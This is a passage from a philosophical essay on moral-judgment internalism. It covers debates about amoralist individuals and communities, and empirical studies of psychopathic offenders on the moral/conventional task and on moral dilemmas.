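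Externalists can explain the contrast between the two Noras differently. While Nora cared, her conduct was good evidence that she made moral judgments, and people don't usually lose a concept when they lose interest in it. We have no such evidence about the Nora who never cared, which is a reason to be less sure that she makes moral judgments, but not a reason to think she *can't*.

### Milton's Satan and the lifelong amoralist

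In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Simon Blackburn considers Milton's Satan, who seems to know what is good and to pursue evil because it is evil. Blackburn replies that people can act against attitudes they still have, as Othello does when he smothers Desdemona while still loving her. Satan may likewise still feel the pull of what he has rejected. In *Paradise Lost* he was an angel before he rebelled, and he bids farewell to remorse in the same speech in which he takes evil as his good.

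Blackburn also thinks that we understand characters like Satan only against a background in which ethics motivates. Bedke (2008), in *Moral judgment purposivism*, quotes his comparison of such characters to a dislocated joint, which we can recognize only because joints are normally in place. Blackburn concludes that externalists can win individual battles but that "internalists win the war". The background may be psychological, if the person is otherwise moved by duty, or social, if the people around him insist on it.

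A lifelong amoralist has no moral past, only a moral community around him. Blackburn says that someone with nothing but "settled, cold unconcern" for his duty pays it lip service and merely labels what other people regard as good. This is Hare's inverted-commas reading again, and it is no easier to apply to an amoralist who disagrees with everyone around him. Blackburn seems to think that other people's concern lets us make sense of the lifelong amoralist's moral talk, but not that it gives him moral judgments of his own.

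### Whose motivation counts

On the individual version of deferred internalism, a person's moral judgments need support from her own motivation, now or in the past. Satan meets this condition, but a lifelong amoralist doesn't, whatever community she lives in. We would have to ask about John the killer's childhood to know whether he judges robbery wrong. Bedke rejects this version because lifelong amoralists seem conceivable to him. It is also unclear how much past motivation is enough. If Nora felt guilty for one week when she was six, it is hard to see why that should settle what she now thinks about a diary.

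In 1990, James Dreier proposed a mixed version, in which an unmoved person can make moral judgments if she used to be morally motivated or if her judgments connect to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate. This fits his theory that "good" refers, roughly, to a property the speaker likes actions to have. An amoralist likes no such property, so Dreier lets her former motives, or other people's, determine what she means by "good".

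Dreier supports his view with the example of a community of "Sadists", which Tresan (2008) describes in *Metaethical Internalism*. The Sadists apply a word to helping, honesty and fidelity, as we apply "right", but these things repel them. Dreier thinks they don't believe that helping is right. Tresan agrees, but admits that strictly this shows only that people can't be thoroughly repelled by what they think is right, not that they must be attracted to it. The Sadists are like Eugenie, who is drawn to what she calls wicked. To test whether a community can be indifferent to what it thinks is right, we need people more like Patrick.

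Tresan (2009), in *The Challenge of Communal Internalism*, defends a communal version of internalism, on which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with the same content come with motivation in the believer's community. He compares moral beliefs to money. Nothing would be money if nobody ever bought anything with it, but a dollar bill that a shopkeeper frames and never spends is still money. Amoralists are therefore possible, "though not without some moralists", and an amoralist need not ever have been motivated by her own moral beliefs.

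### Planets, parents and inspiring beliefs

Tresan's comparison with planets makes it less strange that other people's motives could affect whether one of Nora's beliefs is a moral belief. Two bodies could be alike down to the last atom, but only the one that orbits a star is a planet. A belief may likewise be moral because of what accompanies it.

Tresan thinks philosophers overlook this possibility because they confuse two kinds of claim. "Necessarily, parents have children" is true, because nobody counts as a parent without a child. "Parents necessarily have children" is false if it means that the people who are parents had to have children, since any of them could have stayed childless. Similarly, it may be that a belief must come with motivation to count as moral, but that the same belief could have existed without motivation.

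This matters for the non-cognitivists' argument that moral judgments can't be beliefs, because they necessarily come with motivation and beliefs don't motivate by themselves. An example of Tresan's helps to show that this argument is invalid. Joe believes that God loves him, and the thought cheers him up every morning, so it is an inspiring belief. Necessarily, inspiring beliefs inspire. But no belief inspires by itself, since the same belief might not inspire Joe's sister. If the argument were valid, it would follow that inspiring beliefs aren't beliefs, which is absurd. Non-cognitivists need the stronger premise that something in the moral judgment itself guarantees the motivation, and people's reluctance to credit amoralists with moral judgments doesn't support that premise.

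The communal version is even harder for non-cognitivists to accept, because it implies that an individual can make moral judgments without any motivation. If a lifelong amoralist can judge that an act is wrong, his judgment doesn't seem to be a desire or anything like one. Björklund and colleagues find it unclear how Blackburn, a non-cognitivist, can accept deferred internalism. Brink could accept the communal version much more easily. He could still hold that moral judgments are beliefs about natural facts, and add only that we call these beliefs moral only if people generally care about those facts.

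Tresan's view implies that a moral belief might not have been a moral one. Blackburn raised this worry, and Tresan answers that the same is true of cars. The object in your driveway could have come together by chance in a universe without minds, and then it wouldn't have been a car, because nobody would have made or used it for driving.

A more serious worry is that this makes communal internalism a claim about labels. Tresan allows that people who care nothing for morality could have beliefs with exactly the content of ours. But he thinks a belief has to play a certain role in guiding action to count as the belief that racism is *wrong*, so he denies that any of them would have that belief. An externalist could reply that if these people represent racism just as we do, they have everything that possessing the concept requires. Tresan's answer depends on whether we would refuse to say that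 such people have moral beliefs, so he needs an example of a community like that.

### Communities that have never cared

Lenman imagines a planet called Amorality, whose universities have morality departments where "moral scientists" successfully discover and record the moral facts. The inhabitants find these facts interesting, as we might find astrophysics, but the facts don't affect what anyone wants or does. Lenman thinks the story is preposterous, and that it wouldn't be if externalism were true.

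His explanation is that amoralists use moral words only in inverted commas, and on Amorality nobody thinks anything good in the ordinary sense, so there are no such judgments to report. He also imagines that the inhabitants don't eat, and that their scientists study a property that happens to belong to all and only delicious foods. Our chefs would welcome the results, but the scientists wouldn't be judging anything delicious, since they have no idea that these foods are good to eat. This is persuasive about deliciousness, which plainly depends on how things taste to someone. Brink thinks moral facts don't depend on anyone's responses in this way, so he can deny that the cases are alike.

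Unlike Tresan, Lenman concludes that individual amoralists are impossible too. An externalist might say that Amorality seems absurd only because human nature ties us so closely to morality. Lenman replies that a single amoralist should then seem just as absurd. Bedke finds the step from planets to individuals poorly supported, because even if amoralists need a background of other people's motivation, an amoralist among us has one. He also objects that Lenman leaves it unclear whether the scientists' words mean anything, when the dispute is supposed to be about motivation.

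Bedke designed his own example, Amoralsville, to avoid that problem. A dictator there severely punishes roughly the acts that we consider wrong. People keep their contracts and help each other, but only out of self-interest and fear. They have no moral words until they pick up our radio broadcasts and learn to apply "right" and "wrong" as we do. They start classifying acts for fun, and this becomes a fad, but their verdicts never motivate anyone. Bedke thinks it intuitively clear that they make no moral judgments.

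This is a better test than Amorality, because the residents' words get their meaning from us. But the broadcasts also connect the residents to people who do care. Dreier requires only a connection to a practice in which moral judgments often motivate, so he might have to say that the residents make moral judgments. In *Minds and Morals*, Sawyer (2014) builds on Burge to argue that unmoved people can make moral judgments with concepts they only partly grasp, and the residents could be doing the same.

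Besides appealing to intuition, Bedke argues that moral judgments evolved partly to motivate cooperative behavior, so motivating people is one of their purposes, as pumping blood is a purpose of the heart. On this view, an amoralist among us makes defective moral judgments, much as a patient may have a defective heart. The verdicts in Amoralsville never had that purpose, so they aren't even defective moral judgments. This explains why Bedke treats the cases differently, but an externalist can accept the whole evolutionary account and still deny that it shows what a moral judgment is.

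### The planet Alpha

As Bedke describes it, Joshua Gert and Alfred Mele replied to Lenman in 2005 by imagining another planet, Alpha, whose inhabitants have a strong genetic tendency to develop a desire to do whatever they morally ought to do. Then a worldwide catastrophe plunges them all into deep listlessness. They still judge that they ought to do things, but none of them is moved to act any more. Gert and Mele think this could happen, and Bedke suspects that many people will agree.

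If they are right, a community can make moral judgments at a time when none of its members has any moral motivation. But Bedke points out that the inhabitants of Alpha used to be motivated, and that their moral judgments evolved to guide their actions. Alpha therefore refutes internalists who require other people to be motivated *now*, but not those who also count the community's past. Bedke argues more generally that externalists who find communities of amoralists conceivable tacitly assume such a background.

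That is a fair criticism of Alpha, where the background is part of the story, but it is less convincing as a general explanation of why externalists think as they do. Everyone who considers these cases learned the word "wrong" among people who care about wrongdoing. If that is enough to show that they tacitly rely on such a background, no case an externalist could imagine would count against Bedke.

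Alpha also raises the question of how long a moral past continues to matter. Suppose children born after the catastrophe never feel any moral motivation, but their parents teach them which acts are wrong and why. It seems arbitrary to say that the parents make moral judgments and the children don't. Bedke wonders whether we would gradually stop counting the judgments on Alpha as moral if the listlessness persisted, and he doubts that there is a sharp line between communities like ours and Amoralsville.

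### What the communal version implies about Nora

If the communal version is right, Nora can judge that reading the diary is wrong even if she has never cared about such things, because the people around her do. If she had written the same column in Amoralsville, neither she nor her readers would have had any moral thoughts. We could not tell which of these Noras we had met by interviewing her or scanning her brain.

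On the communal version, oddly, if an Amoralsville resident moved to our town, his verdicts would apparently become moral judgments at some point without any change in him. Tresan can accept this, since a drifting rock also becomes a planet if a star captures it. But Björklund and colleagues think Tresan may also hold that a person's own motivation isn't enough if nobody else in her community is motivated. If so, the first Amoralsville resident to be horrified by cruelty and risk her life to stop it would not be judging that cruelty is wrong, which is harder to accept. Dreier's mixed version and Bedke's account of purposes may have trouble with this reformer too, unless they count her own present motivation. Deferred internalism, as Björklund and colleagues define it, can count her judgment as moral because it motivates her.

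### Whether we might all be amoralists

In *Internalists Beware*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that the community of amoralists might be our own. According to their "cynical hypothesis", evolution made people dislike other people's wrongdoing and want to *appear* moral, but gave them no moral motive to avoid doing wrong themselves. People have come to believe that they act for moral reasons because those who believe their own excuses are more convincing.

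They illustrate the idea with experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, who asked people to divide a pleasant task and a boring one between themselves and a stranger. The participants could toss a coin in private. Among those who said they had tossed it, 90% gave themselves the pleasant task, the same proportion as among those who hadn't. When participants had to face a mirror, the figure for coin tossers fell to 50%, as a fair coin would produce. The results fit both the cynical hypothesis and the ordinary view that people have moral motives and often cheat. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the ordinary view is much more likely.

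They need only claim that the hypothesis could turn out to be true without our having to conclude that nobody has ever thought anything was wrong. They contrast moral judgments with phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Chemists stopped believing in it because it had no role left in explaining combustion. But if we found out that we were all cynics, we would still have good reasons to keep track of what people think is wrong, because this would still affect whom they blame and how they settle disputes.

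Björnsson and Francén Olinder use an example from Saul Kripke to illustrate a possible mistake in how people think about Amoralsville. If explorers found reptiles in a remote jungle that looked just like tigers, we would say that they weren't tigers. But if all the animals we have ever called tigers turned out to be reptiles, we would say that tigers are reptiles. People who deny that amoral communities make moral judgments may similarly be comparing them with us, whom they assume morality motivates. If so, they mistake a difference from familiar cases for a conceptual impossibility.

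I find this convincing as an objection to anyone who thinks that moral judgments require specifically moral motives somewhere in the community. But the cynics' moral judgments still affect what they do, because they care about looking good, whereas the verdicts in Amoralsville affect nothing. So one could say that the cynics make moral judgments and the residents of Amoralsville don't. Björnsson and Francén Olinder accept that our concept may require moral opinions to belong to a system of opinions that often affects motivation. They also accept that psychologists might discover that our actual moral judgments motivate by nature. We might then refuse to count anything else as a moral judgment, but this would be a result of one theory of moral judgments, not a requirement that every theory has to meet.

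Ridge (2018), in *Internalists Relax*, defends internalism by appealing to judgments about blame. He argues that if I would deserve blame for not repaying a loan, I must have decisive reason to repay it. So if I think I would deserve blame while deciding what to do, I must be motivated to repay or else be irrational. He adds that someone who recognizes decisive moral reasons but repays only for some flimsy selfish reason is less than fully rational, unless they think they also have decisive selfish reasons.

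Svavarsdóttir has already questioned the step from blame to reasons, in her reply to Skorupski about Patrick. Even if Ridge is right about that step, his conclusion is consistent with the cynical hypothesis. He accepts that we might all be cynics who make judgments about blame, so long as we are all irrational or always happen to see decisive selfish reasons to do what morality requires. His argument therefore gives communal internalists no reason to think that a society without moral motives would lack moral concepts.

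## The moral/conventional task and what psychopathic offenders do on it

Psychopathic offenders, unlike Nora and the residents of Amoralsville, are real people whom psychologists can interview. Since the 1990s, several researchers have read offenders short stories about misbehavior at school and asked them what, if anything, was wrong with it. This moral/conventional task tests whether people treat harmful acts differently from breaches of mere social rules. The psychologist James Blair published the best-known study of psychopaths' answers in 1995. Many philosophers concluded from his results that psychopaths don't grasp what is distinctive about moral wrongs, but later researchers have only partly confirmed those results.

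### How the task works

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, devised the task in the 1970s because he suspected that young children see a difference in kind between hitting a classmate and wearing pajamas to school. His teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg, thought that until about the age of six, children understand wrong behavior as little more than behavior that adults punish. If so, they would see no such difference.

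Turiel needed a way to tell whether a child's judgment was a moral one. According to Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took his criteria from philosophers. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments are universalizable. Turiel took this to mean that a girl who thinks it wrong to push someone off a swing at her school should also think it wrong in another town or another century. Alan Gewirth had argued that institutions can't cancel moral obligations. So the girl should still think pushing is wrong even if the principal says no rule forbids it, which means she treats the wrong as authority-independent. Turiel also expected children to explain these judgments by mentioning harm, injustice or rights, and to treat a rule about pajamas as a local arrangement that someone in charge could change.

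Over the next decade, researchers found this pattern repeatedly. Most children showed it by age four, and often earlier, which counted against Kohlberg's theory.

The version that Blair used has eight stories. Dolan and Fullam (2010), in *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, list them. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, smashes the school piano, or takes someone's bag. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher. After each story, the researcher asks four questions:

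1. Is it OK to do this?
2. How bad was it, on a scale from 1 to 10?
3. Why is it bad?
4. If the teacher said that anybody can do it, would it be OK?

None of these questions is about other places or times, so this version of the task doesn't test universalizability. On the two yes-or-no questions, "no" scores 1 and "yes" scores 0. A researcher might score typical answers from a girl called Mia like this:

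| Question | One child hits another | A boy wears a skirt |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK? | No (1) | No (1) |
| How bad? | 8 | 3 |
| Why is it bad? | It will hurt him (victim's welfare) | It's not acceptable (social norm) |
| OK if the teacher allows it? | No (1) | Yes (0) |

If Mia treats the other six stories the same way, she scores 4 out of 4 on the moral stories whether or not the teacher gives permission. On the conventional stories, she scores 4 under the school's ordinary rules and 0 when the teacher gives permission. The 4-point gap between her moral and conventional scores when the teacher gives permission is the best evidence that she distinguishes the two kinds of story.

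Two opposite ways of answering would remove that gap. A very strict boy might say that all eight acts are wrong whatever the teacher says, treating talking in class like hitting. He would score 4 and 4, a gap of zero. A very obedient boy might say that the teacher can permit all eight, including hitting. He would score 0 and 0, so his gap would also be zero.

### Blair's study

Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all in detention. Most people find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, and Blair thought this reaction plays a large part in teaching children that hurting others is wrong. A child without the reaction might learn only that hitting is against the rules. Blair therefore expected psychopaths to say that hitting is fine if a teacher allows it.

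Instead, like the strict boy, the psychopathic offenders tended to say that none of the acts was acceptable, no matter who permitted it. These acts included wearing skirts and talking in class. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was bad.

Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, finds the first result rather mysterious, because it is unclear why psychopaths who can't see that some wrongs are authority-independent would say that every wrong is. Blair explained the result by saying that the men wanted to seem reformed. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes them as psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". Such a patient might hope that showing great respect for rules would get him released sooner.

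This explanation is incomplete, because the other ten men also wanted to get out, and they didn't claim that a teacher could never allow a boy to wear a skirt. Blair can say that the psychopaths' answers were too strict because they didn't know which rules ordinary people think a teacher can change. But a psychopath who did know this might still have decided that strict answers were safer. The checklist Blair used to identify the psychopaths includes manipulation and lying, so the psychopaths may have been more willing than the other men to give answers they didn't believe. We can't tell from ten men's answers which explanation is right.

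Impression management also doesn't explain why the psychopaths mentioned victims less often. A man who wants to look reformed has good reason to say that hitting hurts people. Perhaps the psychopaths didn't think of the victims, which would be better evidence for Blair's theory than their strictness.

Levy mentions that some philosophers take the answers at face value and conclude that psychopaths regard all norms as moral. This fits what the men said about the teacher's permission. But it would be strange if men who had committed serious crimes sincerely thought that talking in class was wrong no matter who permitted it.

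Hare's inverted-commas account would not lead us to expect these answers either. Most people think that a teacher may allow talking in class. If Blair's psychopaths had used "wrong" only to report what most people think, they would have given that answer, unless they were mistaken about what most people think.

Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, thinks this is roughly what happened. He distinguishes judgments that psychopaths base on what they themselves treat as reasons from "deferential" judgments, in which they copy or describe ordinary people's point of view. (These are closer to Hare's inverted-commas uses than to deference in Burge's sense.) Psychopaths mostly agree with other people about what is wrong, but Finlay says they obviously give no weight to other people's welfare or to "the rules" they like to cite when they decide what to do. He concludes that their judgments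 are deferential, and that they make mistakes because they often don't understand the emotions that other people's reasons depend on.

Finlay's proposal explains why psychopaths cite rules where others would mention a victim. It explains their strictness less well, because a poor mimic should sometimes be too lenient as well. Finlay also infers from psychopaths' behavior that they are not giving their own views. Externalists won't accept this inference, since they think people can have a moral view of their own and ignore it.

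### Children and adolescents

Blair later tested children with psychopathic traits, alone in 1997 and with two colleagues in 2001. Dolan and Fullam report that these children did not differ from others in how wrong or serious they judged the acts to be under ordinary rules, but they distinguished less between moral and conventional acts when the teacher gave permission. They mentioned victims as often as other children did in the 1997 study, but less often in the larger 2001 study when the teacher had given permission.

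Dolan and Fullam tested 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England. All the boys had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression or serious rule-breaking, and their offenses ranged from theft to homicide. Dolan and Fullam used a youth version of Hare's checklist to sort the boys into groups with high (45 boys), medium (31) and low (39) psychopathy scores. The person who read the boys Blair's eight stories didn't know their scores.

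Under ordinary rules, the three groups distinguished equally well between moral and conventional acts. Compared with the low group, the high group was more likely to say that both kinds of act were OK and rated the conventional ones as less serious. When the teacher gave permission, the high group distinguished between the two kinds less than the medium group did. Dolan and Fullam describe these results as only a partial replication of the earlier findings.

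Dolan and Fullam's result may not show even that much. If psychopathic traits weaken the distinction, the boys with the most traits should differ most from the boys with the fewest, but the reported difference is between the high and medium groups. With several groups and several questions, one difference could easily be due to chance. A smaller gap could also mean either that the boys were stricter about conventional violations, such as wearing a skirt, or that they were more willing to let authority decide whether hitting is acceptable.

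The boys' leniency under ordinary rules is more informative about Blair's explanation. Dolan and Fullam kept all answers confidential from custodial and professional staff, so the boys had less to gain by seeming reformed. The most psychopathic boys were more lenient than the others, whereas Blair's patients had been stricter. We would expect this difference if Blair's patients were trying to seem reformed, but the boys were also much younger and may have differed from the patients in other ways.

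Later summaries sometimes leave out these details. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* cites Dolan and Fullam and Blair for the claim that boys with such traits "fail to make the distinction" when an authority permits the act. But distinguishing less than another group is not the same as failing to distinguish.

Other researchers describe a similar mixture in *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits in their study could tell moral violations from breaches of social rules but reasoned abnormally about morality in many other ways. Psychopathic adults seem to have fewer of these abnormalities. The researchers suggest that adults' moral reasoning may have matured, or that adults may just be better at giving answers people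 approve of.

### Making strict answers useless

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the task so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they tested 109 incarcerated offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group of people outside prison. They gave participants a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to pick out that half.

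To see why this helps, suppose the list consisted of Blair's eight stories, four moral and four conventional. If a man says all eight acts would be wrong even if the teacher allowed them, he gets the moral stories right and the conventional ones wrong, and we can't tell whether he knows the difference. If he has to pick exactly four, he can impress the researchers only by picking the moral ones.

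Aharoni and colleagues found that an offender's total score on the psychopathy checklist didn't predict how well he did on the task, but his IQ and his scores on some parts of the checklist did. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, and offenders with higher scores on the checklist's affective items did worse.

This last finding makes the study less reassuring than the result for total scores suggests. The four affective items, which include lack of remorse, come closest to what makes John the killer interesting. The total score combines them with sixteen others, many about conduct, so it could easily hide an effect of emotional coldness. But researchers who look at several parts of a checklist are also more likely to find an effect in one of them by chance.

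Aharoni and colleagues conclude only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. Levy takes them to conclude that psychopaths' moral knowledge is intact, a much stronger claim that their study couldn't establish.

### Levy's objection to forced choice

Levy thinks Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to look reformed but also changed what they were testing. Blair had asked his patients whether they thought an act was wrong. In Levy's view, Aharoni and colleagues were asking offenders whether ordinary people would think the act wrong even if no rule forbade it. Someone can answer that by knowing how other people use moral words. Searle's anthropologist would do well on such a test about the Anglo-Saxons, whatever her own view of promises.

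Levy also objects that telling offenders how many acts are moral makes the task easier. For example, suppose a man recognizes three of the four moral stories among Blair's eight and has no idea about the other five. If he knows that exactly four are moral, he only has to pick one of the five, so he has a 1 in 5 chance of a perfect score. Without the hint, he would have to guess about each of the five separately, and if he tossed a coin each time, his chance would be 1 in 32.

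Levy thinks the other findings support his interpretation. Intelligent people are good at noticing patterns in how others talk, which would explain why intelligent offenders did better. Offenders who can't work out an answer this way have to rely on their own reactions, so those with shallow emotions do worse.

Intelligence would probably matter, though, even if the offenders were giving their own moral judgments. They had to say whether an act would be wrong if there were no rule against it, which is an odd question, and even people with normal feelings may need some intelligence to understand it. The finding about IQ therefore doesn't show that offenders were copying anyone.

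Levy thinks that many psychopaths know which acts people call morally wrong but don't believe that those acts are wrong. He doesn't infer this from their lack of motivation, as an internalist might. He predicts that if researchers ask the right questions and give psychopaths no reason to make a good impression, psychopaths will deny that some moral requirements are binding on them, and so report that they don't hold the moral views they can describe.

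In *What's Wrong?* (2014), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl separated what offenders personally endorse from what they know about society's standards. An offender could therefore say that most people condemn an act but that he doesn't. If Levy is right, psychopaths should know society's standards about as well as other offenders do but endorse them less. If psychopaths endorse those standards just as much, Levy can't dismiss their answers as predictions of what other people think, because the researchers asked them for their own views.

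He could still dismiss them as lies, since a man who wants to look reformed will claim to endorse whatever standards he knows society has. Separating the two questions also doesn't remove the hint about how many acts are moral. Researchers could stop giving that hint, but then offenders could go back to calling everything wrong. It may be better to keep the answers from staff, as Dolan and Fullam did, provided offenders believe the promise of confidentiality.

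### Grown-up wrongs

All of these researchers assume that someone who understands moral wrongs will treat them as authority-independent. Kelly, Stich and their co-authors doubted that ordinary people do so consistently. The harmful acts in earlier studies, including Blair's interviews with murderers, were always things that children do to each other in the schoolyard. For *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), Kelly, Stich and colleagues recruited 1,635 adults online and asked them about a wider range of harms.

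Each person read two versions of one story. In one pair, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version the law and her principal forbid spanking, and in the other they allow it. Another pair concerned a sergeant who trains elite commandos by threatening and physically abusing them in mock interrogations, which leaves some with injuries that last more than a week. Kelly and colleagues asked whether each act was OK:

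| Harmful act | OK when permitted | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

In four of the six cases, most people still said that the act was wrong when the authorities permitted it, so the earlier pattern partly held. But many people accepted some serious harms once someone in charge had approved them. We wouldn't conclude that the 58% who accepted the commando training lack the concept of moral wrongness. They probably thought that the training might save the soldiers' lives and that a sergeant shouldn't defy his orders. So when a psychopath says that an authority can make a harmful act acceptable, that alone doesn't show that he lacks the concept either.

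Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people generalize their judgments to other times and places. Many people who thought it was wrong for an officer to whip a drunken sailor in 2004 thought it had been OK 300 years earlier. The difference was in the same direction but much smaller for slavery, which 11% said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, compared with 7% for the American South. In most of the stories, people's answers were affected by which version they read first, and Kelly and colleagues say it isn't clear what to make of this.

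Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza replied in 2009 that a harmful act isn't always an unjust one. They repeated some of the experiments and asked people for their reasons. They concluded that people do treat a harm as authority-independent when they think it involves an injustice or violates someone's rights. Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended the original argument in *On the Morality of Harm*. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza's criticism seems right about the commandos, who may have agreed to rough treatment when they volunteered. But it makes the task harder to use on psychopaths, because if a man says the teacher can permit hitting, we have to find out whether he thinks hitting is unjust before we can say he has made a mistake.

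### Whether the criteria belong together

Judgments about harmless acts can also meet one of Turiel's criteria without meeting the other. Orthodox Jewish children told Larry Nucci and Turiel that certain religious rules would hold whatever an authority said, but they didn't apply those rules to everyone. Shaun Nichols found that American college students thought no authority could make disgusting breaches of etiquette acceptable, but didn't think such breaches were wrong everywhere. These judgments were not moral if a moral judgment has to meet both criteria, and if it has to meet only one, we need a reason to choose that one.

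Researchers also disagree about whether moral judgments have to concern harm or injustice. Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked orthodox Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Hindus considered this a serious wrong and, by Shweder's tests, a moral one. Turiel and his colleagues replied that these Hindus believed fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, which might lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. On this view, they had the same idea of morality as Americans but different beliefs about what causes harm.

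Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues therefore used stories in which it is hard to find a victim, such as one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. They asked participants whether anyone was hurt. In Philadelphia and both Brazilian cities they studied, poorer people were more likely than richer people to treat such acts as moral violations. If these were moral judgments, then not all moral judgments depend on noticing that someone suffers, and a psychopath who is insensitive to suffering might still be able to make some.

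Turiel's criteria for moral judgment need a defense, because the philosophers from whom he took them never agreed that moral judgments must be universalizable or authority-independent. Machery and Stich point out that he didn't try to settle these disagreements. They discuss a defense that compares moral judgment with water. Chemists started with obvious samples of water and discovered what the samples had in common. Psychologists might likewise start with obvious moral judgments, such as that it is wrong to hit a classmate, and discover that people who make them nearly always treat the wrong as authority-independent and apply the judgment to other times and places.

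This defense works only if these features reliably go together in obvious cases of moral judgment. Victor Kumar points out in its favor that a few exceptions wouldn't matter. But researchers have now found exceptions even in judgments about whipping and slavery, which are about as obviously moral as any. Machery and Stich think it is still an open question whether the defense succeeds.

### What a teacher's permission can change

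Even if people did answer as Turiel expected, they might be wrong to think that nobody can make a harmful act permissible. Levy points out that boxers allow each other to throw punches, yet the rule against punching people is still clearly a moral rule. Drawing on Shoemaker's *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), he therefore restricts authority-independence to the authority of people other than the victim. Shoemaker argues that the moral/conventional distinction is too fractured to settle whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do, and Finlay accepts this argument, though he disagrees with Shoemaker about much else.

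One of Blair's stories raises this problem. A child smashes the school piano, and the researcher asks whether this would be OK if the teacher said that anybody could do it. A participant might imagine that the school is about to throw the piano away and the teacher wants the children to have some fun. If the people entitled to decide about the piano have agreed, there seems to be nothing wrong with smashing it. Participants who reason this way lose a point for treating a moral wrong as a mere breach of the rules, even though they have been thinking about property and consent.

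Some moral theories also give authority a much larger role. Divine command theorists believe that acts are wrong because God forbids them. Levy thinks that researchers who treat authority-independence as essential to morality simply assume that such theories are false. A divine command theorist might say that God could permit hitting but no teacher could, and it would be absurd to conclude that she has no moral concepts.

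Other properties besides wrongness are also independent of what teachers say. A teacher can't make a short boy tall by calling him tall, because his height depends on other facts. Levy argues that the same is true of nearly every concept. Hitting is wrong largely because it hurts, and it still hurts when a teacher allows it. An amoralist who has learned that people call painful acts "wrong" could infer that hitting stays wrong even with the teacher's permission. So a person might pass the test without making any moral judgments of his own, just as a divine command theorist who makes many might fail a version of it.

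In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (*Mind*), Nicholas Southwood suggests a different way of telling moral from conventional judgments, based on the role that social practices play in grounding them. If Mia objects to the boy's skirt because boys at her school don't wear skirts, her judgment rests on what people there do, whereas her objection to hitting rests on the pain it causes. On this view, researchers can learn more by asking why an act is bad than by asking whether a teacher can permit it. Blair's adult patients mentioned victims less often than other offenders did, but the results for children were mixed. People can also leave out a reason because it seems too obvious, so researchers would need to ask follow-up questions before concluding that a psychopath who cites only "the rules" has no other reason in mind.

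## Other tests of moral judgment in psychopathy

A person can do fairly well on the moral/conventional task by repeating what they have heard about hitting and stealing. Psychologists have also given psychopathic offenders moral dilemmas, which have no standard answers, and asked them to judge people who cause harm by accident. Some have measured reactions that are too fast to control.

### Moral dilemmas

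A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you pull a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people say they would pull the switch. If the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, most people say they would not. Psychologists call pushing the man a personal harm, because it takes direct physical contact, and diverting the trolley an impersonal one. They call the choice to sacrifice one person for several "utilitarian".

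According to the psychologist Joshua Greene, people refuse to push the man because the thought of doing it upsets them, while those who would push him are mostly comparing how many people would live or die. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in social emotions, are unusually willing to inflict personal harms to save others. Psychopaths also have shallow emotions, so psychologists expected them to answer as these patients do.

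In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave 7 impersonal and 14 personal dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, with similar effect sizes (r = 0.52 for the psychopaths, 0.48 for the other offenders and 0.46 for the men with no convictions). The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted harm.

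This is weak evidence that psychopaths answer normally, because the groups were small. If psychopaths differed from other offenders by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect in psychology, a comparison of 14 men with 23 would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. In 8 of the 11 dilemmas where a personal harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths were on average the group most willing to cause the harm.

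The title's claim that psychopaths know right from wrong also goes beyond the data. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether the act was right. And since thoughtful people disagree about these dilemmas, answering them as other men do does not show that a man knows robbery is wrong. To guard against lying, they also asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal, and the psychopaths scored only slightly lower than the others. But a man who wanted to look good would give the approved answers to these questions too.

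To support the claim that psychopaths don't care about right and wrong, Cima and colleagues could cite the men's crimes, their checklist scores, and a test in which the psychopaths' level of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly under stress. They did not measure whether any man's moral judgments motivated him.

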